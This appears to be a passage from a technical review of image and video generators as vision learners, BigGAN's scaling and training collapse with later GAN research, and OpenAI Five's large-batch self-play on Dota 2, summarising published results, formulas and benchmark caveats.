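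In *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners*, Gabeur, Long and colleagues (2026) tried that kind of tuning on the image generator Nano Banana Pro. They mixed a small proportion of vision tasks into its original training data and called the resulting model Vision Banana. It gives every answer as a picture. To find a skateboard, for instance, they prompt it to show the skateboard in pure yellow, and a simple program then collects the yellow pixels.

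Vision Banana estimated distances in metres slightly more accurately than Depth Anything 3, a specialist model, with 92.9% of its estimates close enough to count as correct, against 91.8%. On street scenes, it scored 69.9 for how well its coloured regions overlapped the true ones, against 65.2 for Meta's segmentation model SAM 3. It still generated images about as well as before.

Gabeur and colleagues call these results "zero-shot transfer" because they didn't train Vision Banana on data from the test sets. But they did train it on the same kinds of task, so the results are not zero-shot in the sense of following an instruction without further training. They also compare it mainly with other models that had not trained on those test sets. A specialist model that had trained on the street scenes scored 84.2.

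They conclude that Nano Banana Pro already had the necessary internal representations and that tuning only unlocked them. Di, Wang and Xie (2026) give some evidence on this in *Are Image Generators Zero-Shot Perceivers?*, which tests image generators without tuning. They compared 20 models, including specialists, on 500 pictures from each of 11 test sets.

In one segmentation test, the prompt describes an object indirectly, so the model must work out which object to segment. Untuned Nano Banana Pro scored 70.2 for overlap, while the best specialist system scored 62.5. Vision Banana scored 79.3 on the full version of the test, with help from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The test conditions differ, but much of the segmentation ability clearly existed before tuning.

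The evidence from 3D tasks is weaker. On indoor photographs, the untuned model's depth estimates were off by 12.3% on average, against 4.5% for an older Depth Anything model. None of the untuned generators could reliably map surface normals, the directions surfaces face, although Vision Banana slightly outperforms the best specialist at this. Either the untuned models could not follow the colour code for directions, or they had not learned the geometry well enough. Tuning could have fixed either problem, so we can't tell from Vision Banana's success which it was.

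The generators' clearest advantage was on unusual pictures. Nano Banana Pro scored 55.9 for finding the requested object in manga drawings, while the best specialist scored 18.0. Specialists usually scored higher on ordinary photographs.

Most other generators did much worse than the Nano Banana models. Some redrew the scene instead of marking it, and others returned the picture almost unchanged. *Open-Source Image Editing Models Are Zero-Shot Vision Learners* (2026), which tested three other models, leaves out segmentation of individual objects because the outputs were too inconsistent to decode. Speed is another obstacle. The image editor Qwen-Edit processed 1.5 images a minute, compared with 828 for the older Depth Anything model on the same chip.

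### Do video models reason frame by frame?

Wiedemer and colleagues suggest that a video model can work through a problem frame by frame, as a language model does by writing out its steps. They call this "chain-of-frames". In *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (2025), Guo, Chen and colleagues found promising results over short sequences, but weaknesses in longer chains of cause and effect, strict geometry and abstract logic. They judged the models "not yet reliable" as reasoners on their own.

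*VGI-Bench* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test of 27 tasks, such as mazes, knots and sliding objects, mostly in realistic scenes. It multiplies a score for reaching the goal by a score for obeying the rules along the way, so a video that breaks the rules to reach the right final picture gets little credit. The best model, ByteDance's Seedance 2.0, scored 51.0 out of 100, and Veo 3.1 scored 32.0.

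In one failure, a laptop tilts but the cup on its lid stays where it is. In another, a second car appears halfway through a maze. The scores partly reflect the choice of tasks, because He and colleagues kept a task only if at least one leading model solved an easy example and at least one failed. An AI model judged the videos, and it agreed with people about which of two videos was better only 73% of the time.

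To see when a model settles on an answer, He and colleagues looked at partly denoised videos from four open-source models. At every stage, fewer than 1% of cases changed from a wrong solution to a right one, which suggests that the models rarely correct themselves. Midway through denoising, nearly a quarter of cases changed from one wrong solution to another. *Video Models Reason Early* (2026), a study of mazes, also finds that models commit to a plan early in denoising.

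These results are evidence against taking "chain-of-frames" literally. *Memento* (2026) cites research that locates the reasoning in the denoising steps rather than in the sequence of frames. If the model generates all the frames together, it can't finish one step of a puzzle before starting the next.

*ViDecide* (2026) tests a possible remedy, training a model to generate its frames strictly in order. A model trained this way solved 77.9% of cases in FlowFree, one of the paper's puzzles. Two existing video models already trained on large collections of reasoning tasks solved only 11.3% and 7.7% of a related set of multi-step puzzles.

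The claims for Veo have become a little more cautious. The 2025 preprint of *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* concluded that video models "are on a path" to becoming general-purpose vision models, while the abstract on the ICML conference website says they "may be on a path".

### Physical understanding

A video can look smooth and still break the laws of physics. In Wiedemer and colleagues' survey, Veo 3 correctly showed a stone sinking in 10 of 12 videos. But when they prompted it to show a glass being dropped, the glass landed without breaking and then stood upright on its own.

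*World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (2026) uses a program, rather than viewers' impressions, to judge whether generated videos obey physical laws. The program measures positions and angles in each video and checks whether they fit the relevant law. The 40 tasks cover topics such as mechanics, optics and fluids. Across eight video models, smooth motion from frame to frame did not guarantee good results on these tests.

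Video generators also have difficulty with chains of events. *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future* (2026) analyses 90 cases, ten from each of nine models, in which one event should cause another. Objects moved without a cause in 51 cases and responded wrongly to a force or impact in 47.

The tests also have faults. In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) audited a well-known benchmark that compares generated videos with films of real experiments. The team, which included two people who had worked on the Veo study, revised 57.6% of the test items, and roughly a quarter of all pairs in the ranking of six models swapped places. Small differences between models on such benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that one is better than another.

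### Were the tasks in the training data?

Wiedemer and colleagues call Veo 3's abilities emergent because nobody explicitly trained it for these tasks, but it could still have learned them from examples in its training data. Online videos probably include plenty of maze animations and demonstrations of computer vision software. Veo 3 also scored higher on segmentation when the prompt asked for a green background (0.74) than a white one (0.66). Wiedemer and colleagues suggest that this may come from the many green screens in videos.

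Outsiders can't settle the question for commercial models, because the companies don't disclose their training data. Di and colleagues acknowledge this, and use "zero-shot" to mean only that they did no extra training themselves. For example, the open model Qwen-Edit had the best depth estimates of any untuned generator they tested, and even beat the specialist models on two test sets, but its developers had included depth estimation in its training.

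Di and colleagues offer the manga results as better evidence of generalisation. A generator may have trained on a lot of manga, but probably on very few manga drawings with object outlines marked. The argument is convincing for segmentation but doesn't apply to mazes or physics.

In a VGI-Bench experiment, He and colleagues compared an open video model, Wan2.2, with a version that other researchers had trained on a million examples of artificial reasoning tasks. The trained version improved most on tasks with a structure similar to the training examples, where the score rose from 15.3 to 55.8. On tasks with a different structure, the score rose only from 29.2 to 35.4, and for the older Wan2.1 it fell.

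The results are also only weak evidence of emergence in the other sense, where an ability appears only at a larger scale. Veo 2 and Veo 3 are commercial products released about half a year apart, not two sizes of the same model. The improvement between them could come from more computation, better data or a different design.

### Does a language model do the work?

Google's service for running Veo uses a language model to rewrite each prompt before the video model receives it. If the rewriter solves a puzzle, the video model only has to illustrate the answer. Wiedemer and colleagues acknowledge that the rewriter probably solved their Sudoku puzzle. They treat the rewriter and the video model as one system.

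To check their main results, the researchers gave some of the tasks directly to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could not reliably solve the robot navigation, maze or symmetry tasks from the picture alone. It solved 92% of the smallest mazes as text but only 16% as pictures. This is fairly strong evidence that the prompt rewriter did not solve the mazes, since a rewriter similar to Gemini would struggle to read them from a picture.

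For written problems, the evidence suggests the opposite. Tong and colleagues reported that Sora 2 gave the right spoken answer to 98.9% of a set of school maths problems. It did equally well when they changed the numbers, so it had not simply memorised the answers. But among 115 correctly answered problems of various kinds, only 14% of the videos showed a fully correct written solution.

Tong and colleagues couldn't turn off any prompt rewriter inside Sora 2, so they tested Wan 2.5, an Alibaba video model that lets users switch its rewriter off. Doing so cut the share of maths problems answered correctly in the final frame from 78.4% to zero, and accuracy on a general knowledge test from 74.1% to zero. They infer that Sora 2's ability with written problems probably comes from a rewriter too.

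Performance on visual puzzles seems to depend less on prompt rewriting. He and colleagues wrote prompts that described the full solution as explicitly as they could, which is the most a rewriter could contribute. Some models improved, especially commercial ones, but the gains were limited, and the models often still failed to produce a video that carried out the solution.

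## BigGAN: larger batches, better images and training collapse

Most of today's image and video generators are diffusion models, but in 2018 the best image generators were GANs. They could already make convincing pictures of a single kind of thing, but did much worse on ImageNet's thousand categories. Brock and colleagues tested whether a larger training run would help. The images improved, but training became unstable, and researchers later cited this kind of instability as a reason to move away from GANs.

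### How the two networks compete

In symbols, the generator G turns random numbers z into an image G(z), and D(x) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that an image x is real. The original objective, from 2014, is

min_G max_D E_x[log D(x)] + E_z[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

E_x is an average over real images and E_z is an average over random inputs. The expression approaches its maximum of zero when D gives real images a probability near 1 and generated images a probability near 0. If D can't tell them apart and always outputs 0.5, the value is −1.39. Training alternates between updating D to raise the value and updating G to lower it. The gradient for G passes back through D, so it indicates how each pixel should change to make the image look more real.

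A classifier trains towards fixed answers, but in a GAN each network's loss depends on the current state of the other. A low loss for the generator may only mean that the discriminator is poor. GAN researchers therefore judge progress by the Inception Score and FID, which both use an image classifier called Inception. The Inception Score is high if the classifier assigns each image confidently to one category and the images cover many categories. It ignores variety within a category, so a model that drew the same perfect goldfish every time would lose nothing for it. FID compares the classifier's internal features for real and generated images:

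FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_rΣ_g)^(1/2))

Here μ_r and Σ_r are the mean and covariance (spread) of the features for real images, and μ_g and Σ_g are the corresponding values for generated images. FID gets worse if the generated images look wrong or are too similar to each other.

### Larger batches and wider layers

Brock and colleagues started from SA-GAN, the best ImageNet GAN at the time, and made one change after another. These are their results at 128 by 128 pixels. Width is the relative number of channels (features) in each layer.

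| Batch size | Width | Design changes | Parameters | Steps before collapse | Inception Score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 64 | none (SA-GAN) | 81.5 million | no collapse in 1 million | 52.5 | 18.65 |
| 512 | 64 | none | 81.5 million | no collapse in 1 million | 58.8 | 15.30 |
| 1,024 | 64 | none | 81.5 million | no collapse in 1 million | 63.0 | 14.88 |
| 2,048 | 64 | none | 81.5 million | 732,000 | 76.9 | 12.39 |
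| 2,048 | 96 | none | 173.5 million | 295,000 | 93.0 | 9.54 |
| 2,048 | 96 | shared class embeddings | 160.6 million | 185,000 | 94.9 | 9.18 |
| 2,048 | 96 | also skip connections from the noise | 158.3 million | 152,000 | 98.8 | 8.73 |
| 2,048 | 96 | also orthogonal regularisation | 158.3 million | 165,000 | 99.3 | 8.51 |

With batches eight times larger, the Inception Score was 46% higher than SA-GAN's published 52.5. Brock and colleagues suggest that a larger batch includes more of the kinds of image in the data, which gives both networks better gradients. But they had also halved the learning rates (the step sizes) and given the discriminator two updates for each generator update. Between batches of 512 and 2,048, where these settings were the same, the gain was 31%. The run with the largest batches also processed far more images before it collapsed, about 1.5 billion against SA-GAN's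 256 million if we count one batch per step, so some of the improvement may come from the extra computation.

Making the layers 50% wider, which about doubled the number of parameters, raised the score by another 21%. The three design changes then added only 7%, though two of them made training faster.

The first change concerns how the generator receives the category it should draw. Each category has an embedding, a list of numbers that sets how strongly each layer scales and shifts its features. SA-GAN stored a separate list for every layer, while BigGAN stores one list of 128 numbers per category, from which each layer computes its own scaling and shifting. This saved memory and improved training speed, measured by the number of steps needed to reach a given quality, by 37%. The second change was to feed the random numbers into several layers instead of only the first, so that they can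 directly affect both the layout and the fine detail. At 128 by 128 pixels, BigGAN splits its 120 random numbers into six groups of 20 and sends each group to a different stage.

### Truncation and depth

Orthogonal regularisation made little difference to the scores in the table. It was meant to prepare the generator for the "truncation trick", which people use when generating images with the finished model. During training, the random numbers come from a bell curve centred on zero. With truncation, the user sets a threshold and redraws any number further from zero than that. The pictures become more typical of their category and usually better, but less varied.

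Some large models produced badly distorted colours when they received truncated numbers. To prevent this, Brock and colleagues added a penalty to the generator's loss:

R(W) = β‖WᵀW ⊙ (1 − I)‖²

W is a layer's weight matrix, I is the identity matrix, 1 is a matrix of ones and β sets the strength of the penalty. The symbol ⊙ multiplies matching entries, so the factor (1 − I) removes the diagonal. The remaining entries measure how much the layer's filters overlap, and the penalty pushes the filters to respond to different things. With the penalty, 60% of models worked with truncation, compared with 16% without it.

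The headline Inception Score of 166.5, with an FID of 7.4, comes from a later model, BigGAN-deep, which is four times as deep as BigGAN and uses a different type of block. It scored 124.5 without truncation, and truncation added the other 42 points. About 37% of the 114-point rise over SA-GAN therefore came from truncation, 36% from larger batches and wider layers, 22% from the change to BigGAN-deep, and the rest from smaller design changes. These shares would probably differ if the researchers had made the changes in another order.

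Truncation made the FID worse, however, raising it from 5.7 to 7.4. Brock and colleagues had chosen the threshold so that the model's Inception Score, 166.5, would match the 166 of real photographs from ImageNet's validation set. (The figure of 233 for real photographs is for the training set, on which the classifier had been trained.) The FID of 7.4 therefore shows how much variety the model kept at that score. With stronger truncation, BigGAN-deep reached an Inception Score of 253, higher than that of real photographs, but its FID rose to 25.

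BigGAN-deep has 85 million parameters in its two networks, about half as many as BigGAN, so the gain from depth did not come from adding parameters. The new type of block was probably essential, because an earlier attempt to double BigGAN's depth with the original blocks had made the results worse.

### Why training collapsed

When training collapsed, image quality fell from its best level to its worst within a few hundred steps. Brock and colleagues saved copies of the model during training and used one from just before the collapse.

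The researchers looked for a warning sign of collapse in the singular values of each layer's weights. A layer multiplies its input by a matrix, and the largest singular value is the largest factor by which that matrix can stretch an input. In only a few of the generator's layers, typically including the first, this value grew throughout training and exploded at the collapse. Limiting the value stopped its growth but didn't prevent the collapse, so the growth was a symptom or at most part of the cause.

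The discriminator memorised the training set. It correctly classified more than 98% of the training photographs as real, but only 50 to 55% of photographs it had not trained on, which is no better than random guessing.

Brock and colleagues suggest how memorisation by the discriminator, D, could destabilise training. BigGAN uses a "hinge" loss, in which D outputs a score instead of a probability, and a real image contributes max(0, 1 − D(x)). Once a real image scores above 1, its loss is zero and it no longer affects the updates. If the discriminator has memorised the real images, only the generated ones still affect it, and they push all its scores down. Eventually it would misclassify many real images at once, making the next update unusually large. The researchers saw sharp spikes in the discriminator's singular values that fit this account. But a smaller discriminator, which should memorise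 less, made training worse in their tests.

Another experiment froze one of the networks shortly before a collapse and kept training the other. The discriminator remained stable when the generator was frozen, but freezing the discriminator made the generator collapse immediately, and the discriminator's loss rose above 300 from a normal range of 0 to 3. A generator can apparently exploit the weaknesses of a fixed discriminator quickly, so the discriminator has to keep improving.

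The researchers could prevent collapse by adding a gradient penalty to the discriminator's loss:

R₁ = (γ/2) · E_x‖∇D(x)‖²

The R1 gradient penalty penalises the discriminator if a small change to a real image changes the discriminator's score a lot. At the default strength, γ = 10, training was stable but the Inception Score was 45% lower. At γ = 1 it was still 20% lower. Other ways of restraining the discriminator had similar effects, so Brock and colleagues accepted that training would collapse and stopped it before it did.

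### Stable training on 292 million images

By contrast, training stayed stable for hundreds of thousands of steps on JFT-300M, the Google image collection that Yan and colleagues later used to study pixel prediction. Brock and colleagues kept the 292 million images with the 8,500 most common labels, which gave them more than 200 times as many images as ImageNet.

Extra width also helped more on JFT than on ImageNet, where the researchers had found no benefit from increasing it from 96 to 128. On JFT, FID fell from 23.5 at width 64 to 18.8 at 96 and 13.8 at 128. These scores come from a classifier trained on JFT, so we can't compare them with the ImageNet scores. Real JFT pictures score 1.94, so the largest model was still far from matching them.

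Design mattered here as well as size. At width 64, a model without BigGAN's three design changes had an FID of 48.4, twice that of the full design, even though it had three times as many parameters. Most of the extra parameters were presumably in its separate embeddings for 8,500 categories.

Memorisation would explain why JFT training was more stable. In 165,000 steps with batches of 2,048, a model processes 338 million pictures, again counting one batch per step. That is about 260 passes through ImageNet but little more than one through JFT, so the discriminator has much less chance to memorise the JFT pictures. However, the JFT pictures are also more varied, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of variety and quantity. Brock and colleagues concluded only that larger datasets "may partially alleviate" instability.

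### Interpolation and useful features

If the discriminator memorised the training images, the generator might have done so too. Brock and colleagues searched for the training photographs most similar to the generated images and found that even the closest matches were visibly different. They also moved step by step from one random input to another, and the images changed smoothly from one subject to the next. When they kept the random numbers fixed and changed only the category, the new animal often had the same pose as the old one. Nobody had trained the model to separate pose from category, so this ability was a by-product of training, although the evidence for it is example pictures rather than a measurement.

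A GAN turns random numbers into images, but classifying photographs with its features requires going from images to numbers. In *Large Scale Adversarial Representation Learning*, Donahue and Simonyan (2019) added an encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers like z. They trained the resulting model, BigBiGAN, without labels. Its discriminator receives either a real photograph paired with the encoder's numbers for it or a generated image paired with the random numbers that produced it. If training were perfect, the two kinds of pair would be indistinguishable, and the encoder and the generator would exactly reverse each other.

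In practice, the encoder and generator reversed each other only loosely. When the researchers encoded a photograph of a dog and generated an image from the encoding, they often got another dog of a similar breed, facing the same way. The encoder seems to have kept information that helps with recognising objects. Its linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet was 61.3%, about the same as the best rival methods of the time. Image GPT later beat this result.

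Donahue and Simonyan also tested how much the features depend on the generator. Accuracy was 48.1% in their basic setup, 47.5% with a generator two thirds as wide, and 43.6% with one a third as wide. A better generator led to better features, but changes to the encoder mattered more. A larger encoder with higher-resolution input and a higher learning rate raised accuracy to 60.2%.

### The move to diffusion models

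Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, reported an FID of 2.97 at 128 by 128 pixels, about half of BigGAN-deep's best figure. Their diffusion model also covered more of the variety in the data. It learned to predict the noise ε that the researchers had added to an image, with the loss

‖ε_θ(x_t, t) − ε‖²

where x_t is the noisy image, t is the amount of noise and ε_θ is the network's prediction. Since the researchers know the noise they added, the right answer is fixed, and there is no second network to keep in balance.

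Dhariwal and Nichol's diffusion model borrowed a good deal from GANs, including BigGAN's blocks for changing resolution. They also wanted a counterpart to truncation, so they used a classifier to steer each denoising step towards the requested category, which improves the images but makes them somewhat less varied. The model's main drawback was that it was slow, needing at least 25 passes through its network to match what BigGAN-deep did in one.

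Dhariwal and Nichol wrote that GANs often collapse without carefully chosen settings and are difficult to scale. Branwen disputes this in *GANs Didn't Fail, They Were Abandoned*, an essay from around the end of 2022, arguing that the evidence for instability came from old designs and small datasets, while BigGAN's most relevant result, the stable training on JFT, went largely unnoticed. Branwen asked other researchers for examples of failed large GAN runs and received none. Andrew Brock told Branwen that he had stopped working on BigGAN because his interests had changed, not because of problems with it.

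Branwen also had some first-hand evidence from Tensorfork, a volunteer group that in 2020 trained BigGAN and another GAN, StyleGAN 2, on about 110 million photographs, anime drawings and other pictures. Both trained stably, but StyleGAN 2 produced little more than suggestive blobs. BigGAN's images were poor because of a bug and because the run was far from finished. On ImageNet, BigGAN had collapsed only after its images were good, so the unfinished run is weak evidence that a finished one would have been stable.

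The essay is more convincing when it says that nobody had made the comparison that would settle the matter. Scaling laws are formulas that predict how quality improves with computation. Nobody had published one for GANs, and there was only a modest one for diffusion models. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Image Synthesis with GANs* (2023) later found that StyleGAN-XL, a GAN with 166 million parameters, did about as well as DiT, a diffusion model with 675 million. That study used human judges as well as automatic scores. The human judgments matter because StyleGAN-XL was trained with the help of an ImageNet classifier, which can lower FID without making the images look better.

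### A billion-parameter GAN

Kang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling up GANs for Text-to-Image Synthesis*, made the first serious attempt to train a GAN on the web-scale data used to train text-to-image models. They began by widening StyleGAN 2 until it had almost six times as many parameters, but FID worsened from 29.9 to 34.1.

They then redesigned the model. Among other things, they added attention, filters that change with the text, and feedback at several resolutions. They also used CLIP, an existing model that matches pictures with captions, to help train the generator. These changes lowered FID to 13.7. The new design also allowed the GAN to benefit from scale. When they then enlarged the model about fourfold and trained it for longer with bigger batches, FID fell to 9.2.

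The final system, GigaGAN, has a billion parameters. On a standard test with captions of everyday scenes, it had an FID of 9.09, against 9.62 for the diffusion model Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 10.39 for OpenAI's DALL·E 2. It made an image in 0.13 seconds, compared with 2.9 for Stable Diffusion, and needed about a quarter less computing time to train. Although GigaGAN had a better FID than DALL·E 2, Kang and colleagues acknowledge that its pictures were less realistic and followed the prompts less well.

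### Stability without the loss of quality

BigGAN's developers had found that they could have either stable training or good images. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, present a GAN called R3GAN that has both, at least in their tests. Its loss compares each generated image with a real one:

E[f(D(G(z)) − D(x))], with f(t) = −log(1 + e^(−t))

In an ordinary GAN, the generator can do well by moving all its images just past a single boundary between real and generated, and may never produce some kinds of image. R3GAN makes this harder by comparing generated images with individual real ones. It also applies the gradient penalty around generated images, whereas Brock and colleagues applied it only around real ones.

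In a test with 1,000 kinds of simple image, training failed if the penalty covered only real images. With penalties on both real and generated images, the ordinary loss produced 693 of the 1,000 kinds and the new loss produced all of them. On ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, R3GAN had an FID of 2.09, compared with 4.06 for BigGAN-deep and 2.23 for EDM, a diffusion model that needs 79 passes per image. On photographs of faces at 256 by 256 pixels, it had an FID of 2.75, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN 2. Huang and colleagues also modernised the network, so the new loss accounts for only part of the improvement. They did not test the method on ImageNet at higher resolutions or on large-scale text-to-image generation.

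### Do GANs scale after all?

Hyun, Lee and Heo (2025), in *Scalable GANs with Transformers*, supplied a scaling law of the kind that Branwen had missed. They trained GANs called GAT in four sizes, with transformers for both networks, and found that FID on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels roughly follows

FID ≈ 3.52 × 10⁵ · C^(−0.456)

where C is the total training computation in billions of operations. Ten times the computation should therefore lower FID by about 65%. When they trained the largest model for 60 passes through ImageNet instead of 20, FID fell from 4.02 to 2.18, slightly more than the formula implies.

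Here too, scaling up required other changes. At first, larger models diverged with settings that suited smaller ones. Hyun and colleagues solved this by making the learning rate inversely proportional to the network's width, so doubling the width halves the learning rate. They also used two existing models. One compresses the images so that the GAN can work on a smaller version, and the other, Meta's DINOv2, provides features that the discriminator learns to match.

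In one of their experiments, batches four times larger let their smallest model reach nearly the same FID (15.9 instead of 15.3) in a quarter of the steps. Larger batches saved time but didn't improve the images when the total number of pictures stayed the same. The model was different from BigGAN and much smaller, but the result is a further reason to suspect that some of BigGAN's gain came from processing more pictures.

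Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Flow Models*, offer another explanation of why GANs are hard to train. The GAN objective requires the generated images as a whole to resemble the real ones, but it doesn't specify which random input should produce which image, so there are infinitely many solutions and the generator can drift from one to another. When the researchers used a standard transformer, training diverged until they stabilised it by adding a penalty on the distance between each input and its output, ‖G(z) − z‖², which favours a single solution.

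These are some recent FIDs on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels:

| Model | Trained with a discriminator? | Network passes per image | FID | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN | yes | 1 | 6.95 | Hyun and colleagues |
| GigaGAN (ImageNet version) | yes | 1 | 3.45 | Hyun and colleagues |
| GAT | yes | 1 | 2.18 | Hyun and colleagues |
| Adversarial flow model, 112 layers | yes | 1 | 1.94 | Lin and colleagues |

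Hyun, Lee and Heo (2026), in *Cross-scale Aligned Supervision for Training GANs*, have since reached 1.56 with a successor to GAT. GAT and similar GANs produce rough versions of an image at intermediate layers, and the researchers found that these often showed a different picture from the final one. Adding a penalty for this mismatch improved the result. The best diffusion model in their comparison scores 1.13 but needs 500 passes per image.

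GANs have now lost their other advantage, because newer methods also produce good images in one pass. *One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2026) reports an FID of 1.29 without a discriminator. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Overthinking One-Step Generation?*, reached 1.19. They first trained a network to remove a fixed amount of noise from pictures, then to turn pure noise into images whose features, as measured by existing vision models, match those of real ones. Differences this small may not mean much, though. Park and colleagues mention a model that reached 0.72 because its developers had trained it to minimise the same kind of distance that FID measures.

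Adversarial training is also still used in other systems. According to Lin and colleagues, many of the best generators that need only a few steps start as diffusion models or similar models, and their developers add a discriminator at the end of training because the images would otherwise be slightly blurry.

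## OpenAI Five: self-play with very large batches

Like BigGAN, OpenAI Five learned against an opponent that kept improving, but its opponent was a copy of itself. OpenAI was able to keep training it for ten months, with batches of up to about three million time steps. It won with an existing algorithm run at a much larger scale, although the lab had expected to need new algorithms for a game this long and complicated. However, the system also included a lot of engineering and some hand-written knowledge of the game.

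### Dota 2 as a learning problem

Two teams of five players start in opposite corners of a square map, and a team wins by destroying the ancient, a building in the other team's base. Each player controls one hero, a character with its own abilities. Weaker units called creeps, which no player controls, walk towards the enemy base and fight whatever they meet. Players earn gold by killing creeps and spend it on items that make their hero stronger.

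Dota 2 runs at 30 frames a second for about 45 minutes. OpenAI Five chose an action on every fourth frame, or about 20,000 times per game, compared with about 80 moves in a game of chess and 150 in a game of Go. A team can see only the areas near its own units and buildings, so players have to guess what the enemy is doing elsewhere.

OpenAI Five chose from an average of 8,000 to 80,000 possible actions per decision, depending on the hero, compared with about 35 in chess and 250 in Go. Each action combines a command, such as "attack" or "move", with details such as which unit or grid point to target. Many of these actions are nearly the same, such as moves to adjacent points, so comparing these counts overstates how much harder each decision is than a move in chess.

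### One training cycle

Berner and colleagues ran copies of Dota 2 at about half speed on 80,000 to 172,800 processor cores. At each decision, the game sent a separate pool of GPUs about 16,000 numbers describing what the team could see. The GPUs ran the policy network and returned an action for each hero. In its final version, the network had 159 million parameters. All five heroes used the same parameters, but each had its own LSTM memory and an extra input that identified the hero.

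Every 256 decisions, or 34 seconds of play, the game machines sent their data to another pool of graphics chips, the optimisers. Each optimiser computed a gradient from 120 samples of 16 consecutive time steps. At the peak, 1,536 optimisers processed a batch of 2,949,120 time steps, or about 109 hours of play. The optimisers averaged their gradients and updated the network. Every 32 updates, they published new parameters, which the machines running the policy downloaded about once a minute.

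The update rule was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an existing method that limits how far one batch of experience can change the policy. A second output of the network estimates the reward still to come, and the advantage A measures how much better an action turned out than this estimate. Let r be the action's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability when the agent took it. PPO maximises the average of

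min(r · A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where "clip" forces r into the given range and OpenAI set ε to 0.2. Suppose the policy chose to attack with a probability of 10%, and the attack went better than expected. The update makes attacking more likely, but raising the probability above 12% brings no further gain in this formula.

Training depended on fresh data. At first, OpenAI's machines sent their data only at the end of a game. By then the network had been updated thousands of times, and the data was often useless or harmful. In later tests, using data from about eight versions of the network earlier, a delay of only a few minutes, slowed learning considerably. Using the same data two or three times could halve the speed of learning, and using it eight times could prevent the agent from ever becoming competent.

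The current agent played against itself in 80% of games and against past versions in the other 20%. Without the older opponents, an agent can forget how to beat strategies it no longer uses. OpenAI gave each past version i a score qᵢ and chose it with probability proportional to e^(qᵢ). Whenever the current agent beat a past version, that version's score fell, so opponents that had become too easy were chosen less and less often.

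### From public defeats to the world champions

In August 2018, OpenAI Five won two of three games against a team of very strong players, four of whom had played professionally. According to OpenAI (2018), the audience deliberately picked bad heroes for it in the third game, and before play began the agent's estimate of its chance of winning was 2.9%.

Later that month it lost both of its games at The International, the annual world championship. PC Gamer's *Open AI bots fall to human Dota 2 players at The International* describes how both human teams trapped the bots in situations they couldn't escape. The rules were also harder than before. Previously each hero had its own invulnerable courier, a unit that delivers items, and the constant supply of healing items let the agent attack almost without a break. OpenAI began training with the normal single courier only six days before it published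 the results. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) nevertheless attributes the losses to other causes, and lists the next steps as more training, fixing bugs and removing the remaining hand-written rules.

These are the agent's results against strong teams, from Berner and colleagues' list:

| Date | Opponent | Games won–lost |
|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2018 | Commentators and former professionals | 2–1 |
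| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret (private) | 1–2 |
| 22–23 August 2018 | paiN Gaming, then a team of Chinese stars | 0–2 |
| 5 October 2018 | Team Lithium (private) | 3–0 |
| 16 January 2019 | SG Esports (private) | 4–0 |
| 1 February 2019 | Alliance (private) | 3–0 |
| 13 April 2019 | OG, the world champions | 2–0 |

In its announcement of the victory over OG, OpenAI (2019) attributes the improvement since The International to eight times more training computation. Berner and colleagues also record changes to the agent. Three days after the second loss, OpenAI doubled the size of the LSTM, which increased the network from 44 million to 157 million parameters. It later added new inputs and let the agent decide when to use "buyback", which immediately revives a dead hero in exchange for gold. Of these changes, only the larger network is an increase in scale, and the published experiments don't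 separate its effect from those of the other changes.

The figure of 770 petaflop/s-days for the full run covers only the optimisers, which accounted for roughly 30% of the cost. The chips that chose actions and the processors that ran the games each accounted for about the same share.

A few days after the match, OpenAI let the public play against the agent online to find out whether anyone could beat it reliably with an unusual strategy. The agent won 7,215 of 7,257 games, or 99.4%. Those wins include 3,140 games that the human team abandoned, sometimes right after hero selection. Without those games, the agent won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0%.

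GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reports that the first human win came after 459 games and that one team won ten. People won only 42 games in all, so that team had probably found an effective approach rather than just been lucky. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer at the time, said that nobody had found an easy trick of the kind that defeats hand-written bots. Because the event was open to players of every level, it was a better test of whether such tricks existed than of how the agent compared with professionals.

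### Planning without a hierarchy

Many researchers thought that a game this long would need a method such as hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which one part of a system sets intermediate goals and another part tries to reach them. OpenAI had thought so too, and wrote in June 2018 that its results were "contrary to our own expectations".

PPO has no such hierarchy. It gives less weight to later rewards by multiplying a reward's weight by a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, for each time step of delay. Berner and colleagues summarise how far ahead this looks with the horizon

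H = T / (1 − γ)

where T is the time between decisions, 0.133 seconds. With γ = 0.998, the horizon is only about 67 seconds. Raising γ to 0.99963 gives six minutes, and 0.99981 gives almost twelve. A reward exactly one horizon away counts for about 37% of its full value.

The researchers took a skilled agent with a horizon of three minutes and continued its training with horizons from 45 seconds to 12 minutes. Versions trained with longer horizons beat the original agent more often, though the gains became smaller at the longest horizons. Twelve minutes is about 5,400 decisions, so the method could apparently learn from consequences thousands of steps later.

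The shaped rewards made it easier for PPO to connect actions with a distant result. In a separate small experiment, the researchers based the reward only on winning or losing and extended the horizon to an hour. The agent learned much more slowly, but reached a TrueSkill rating of 155, well above a hand-written bot at about 105. This is stronger evidence that PPO can learn from a distant result, although the rating is far below the final agent's 254.

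These results don't establish that the agent planned, in the sense of aiming for a particular outcome. To investigate, the researchers trained small networks to predict from the LSTM's memory whether a hero would soon help destroy a particular building. As with Image GPT's linear probes, this training didn't change the model being studied. In the first game against OG, the prediction for one tower rose as two heroes attacked it, then fell to zero when the human team chased them away. The memory therefore contained information about what the heroes were likely to do next. But the predictions covered only the next two minutes, so they don't show whether the agent had plans for the next twelve minutes.

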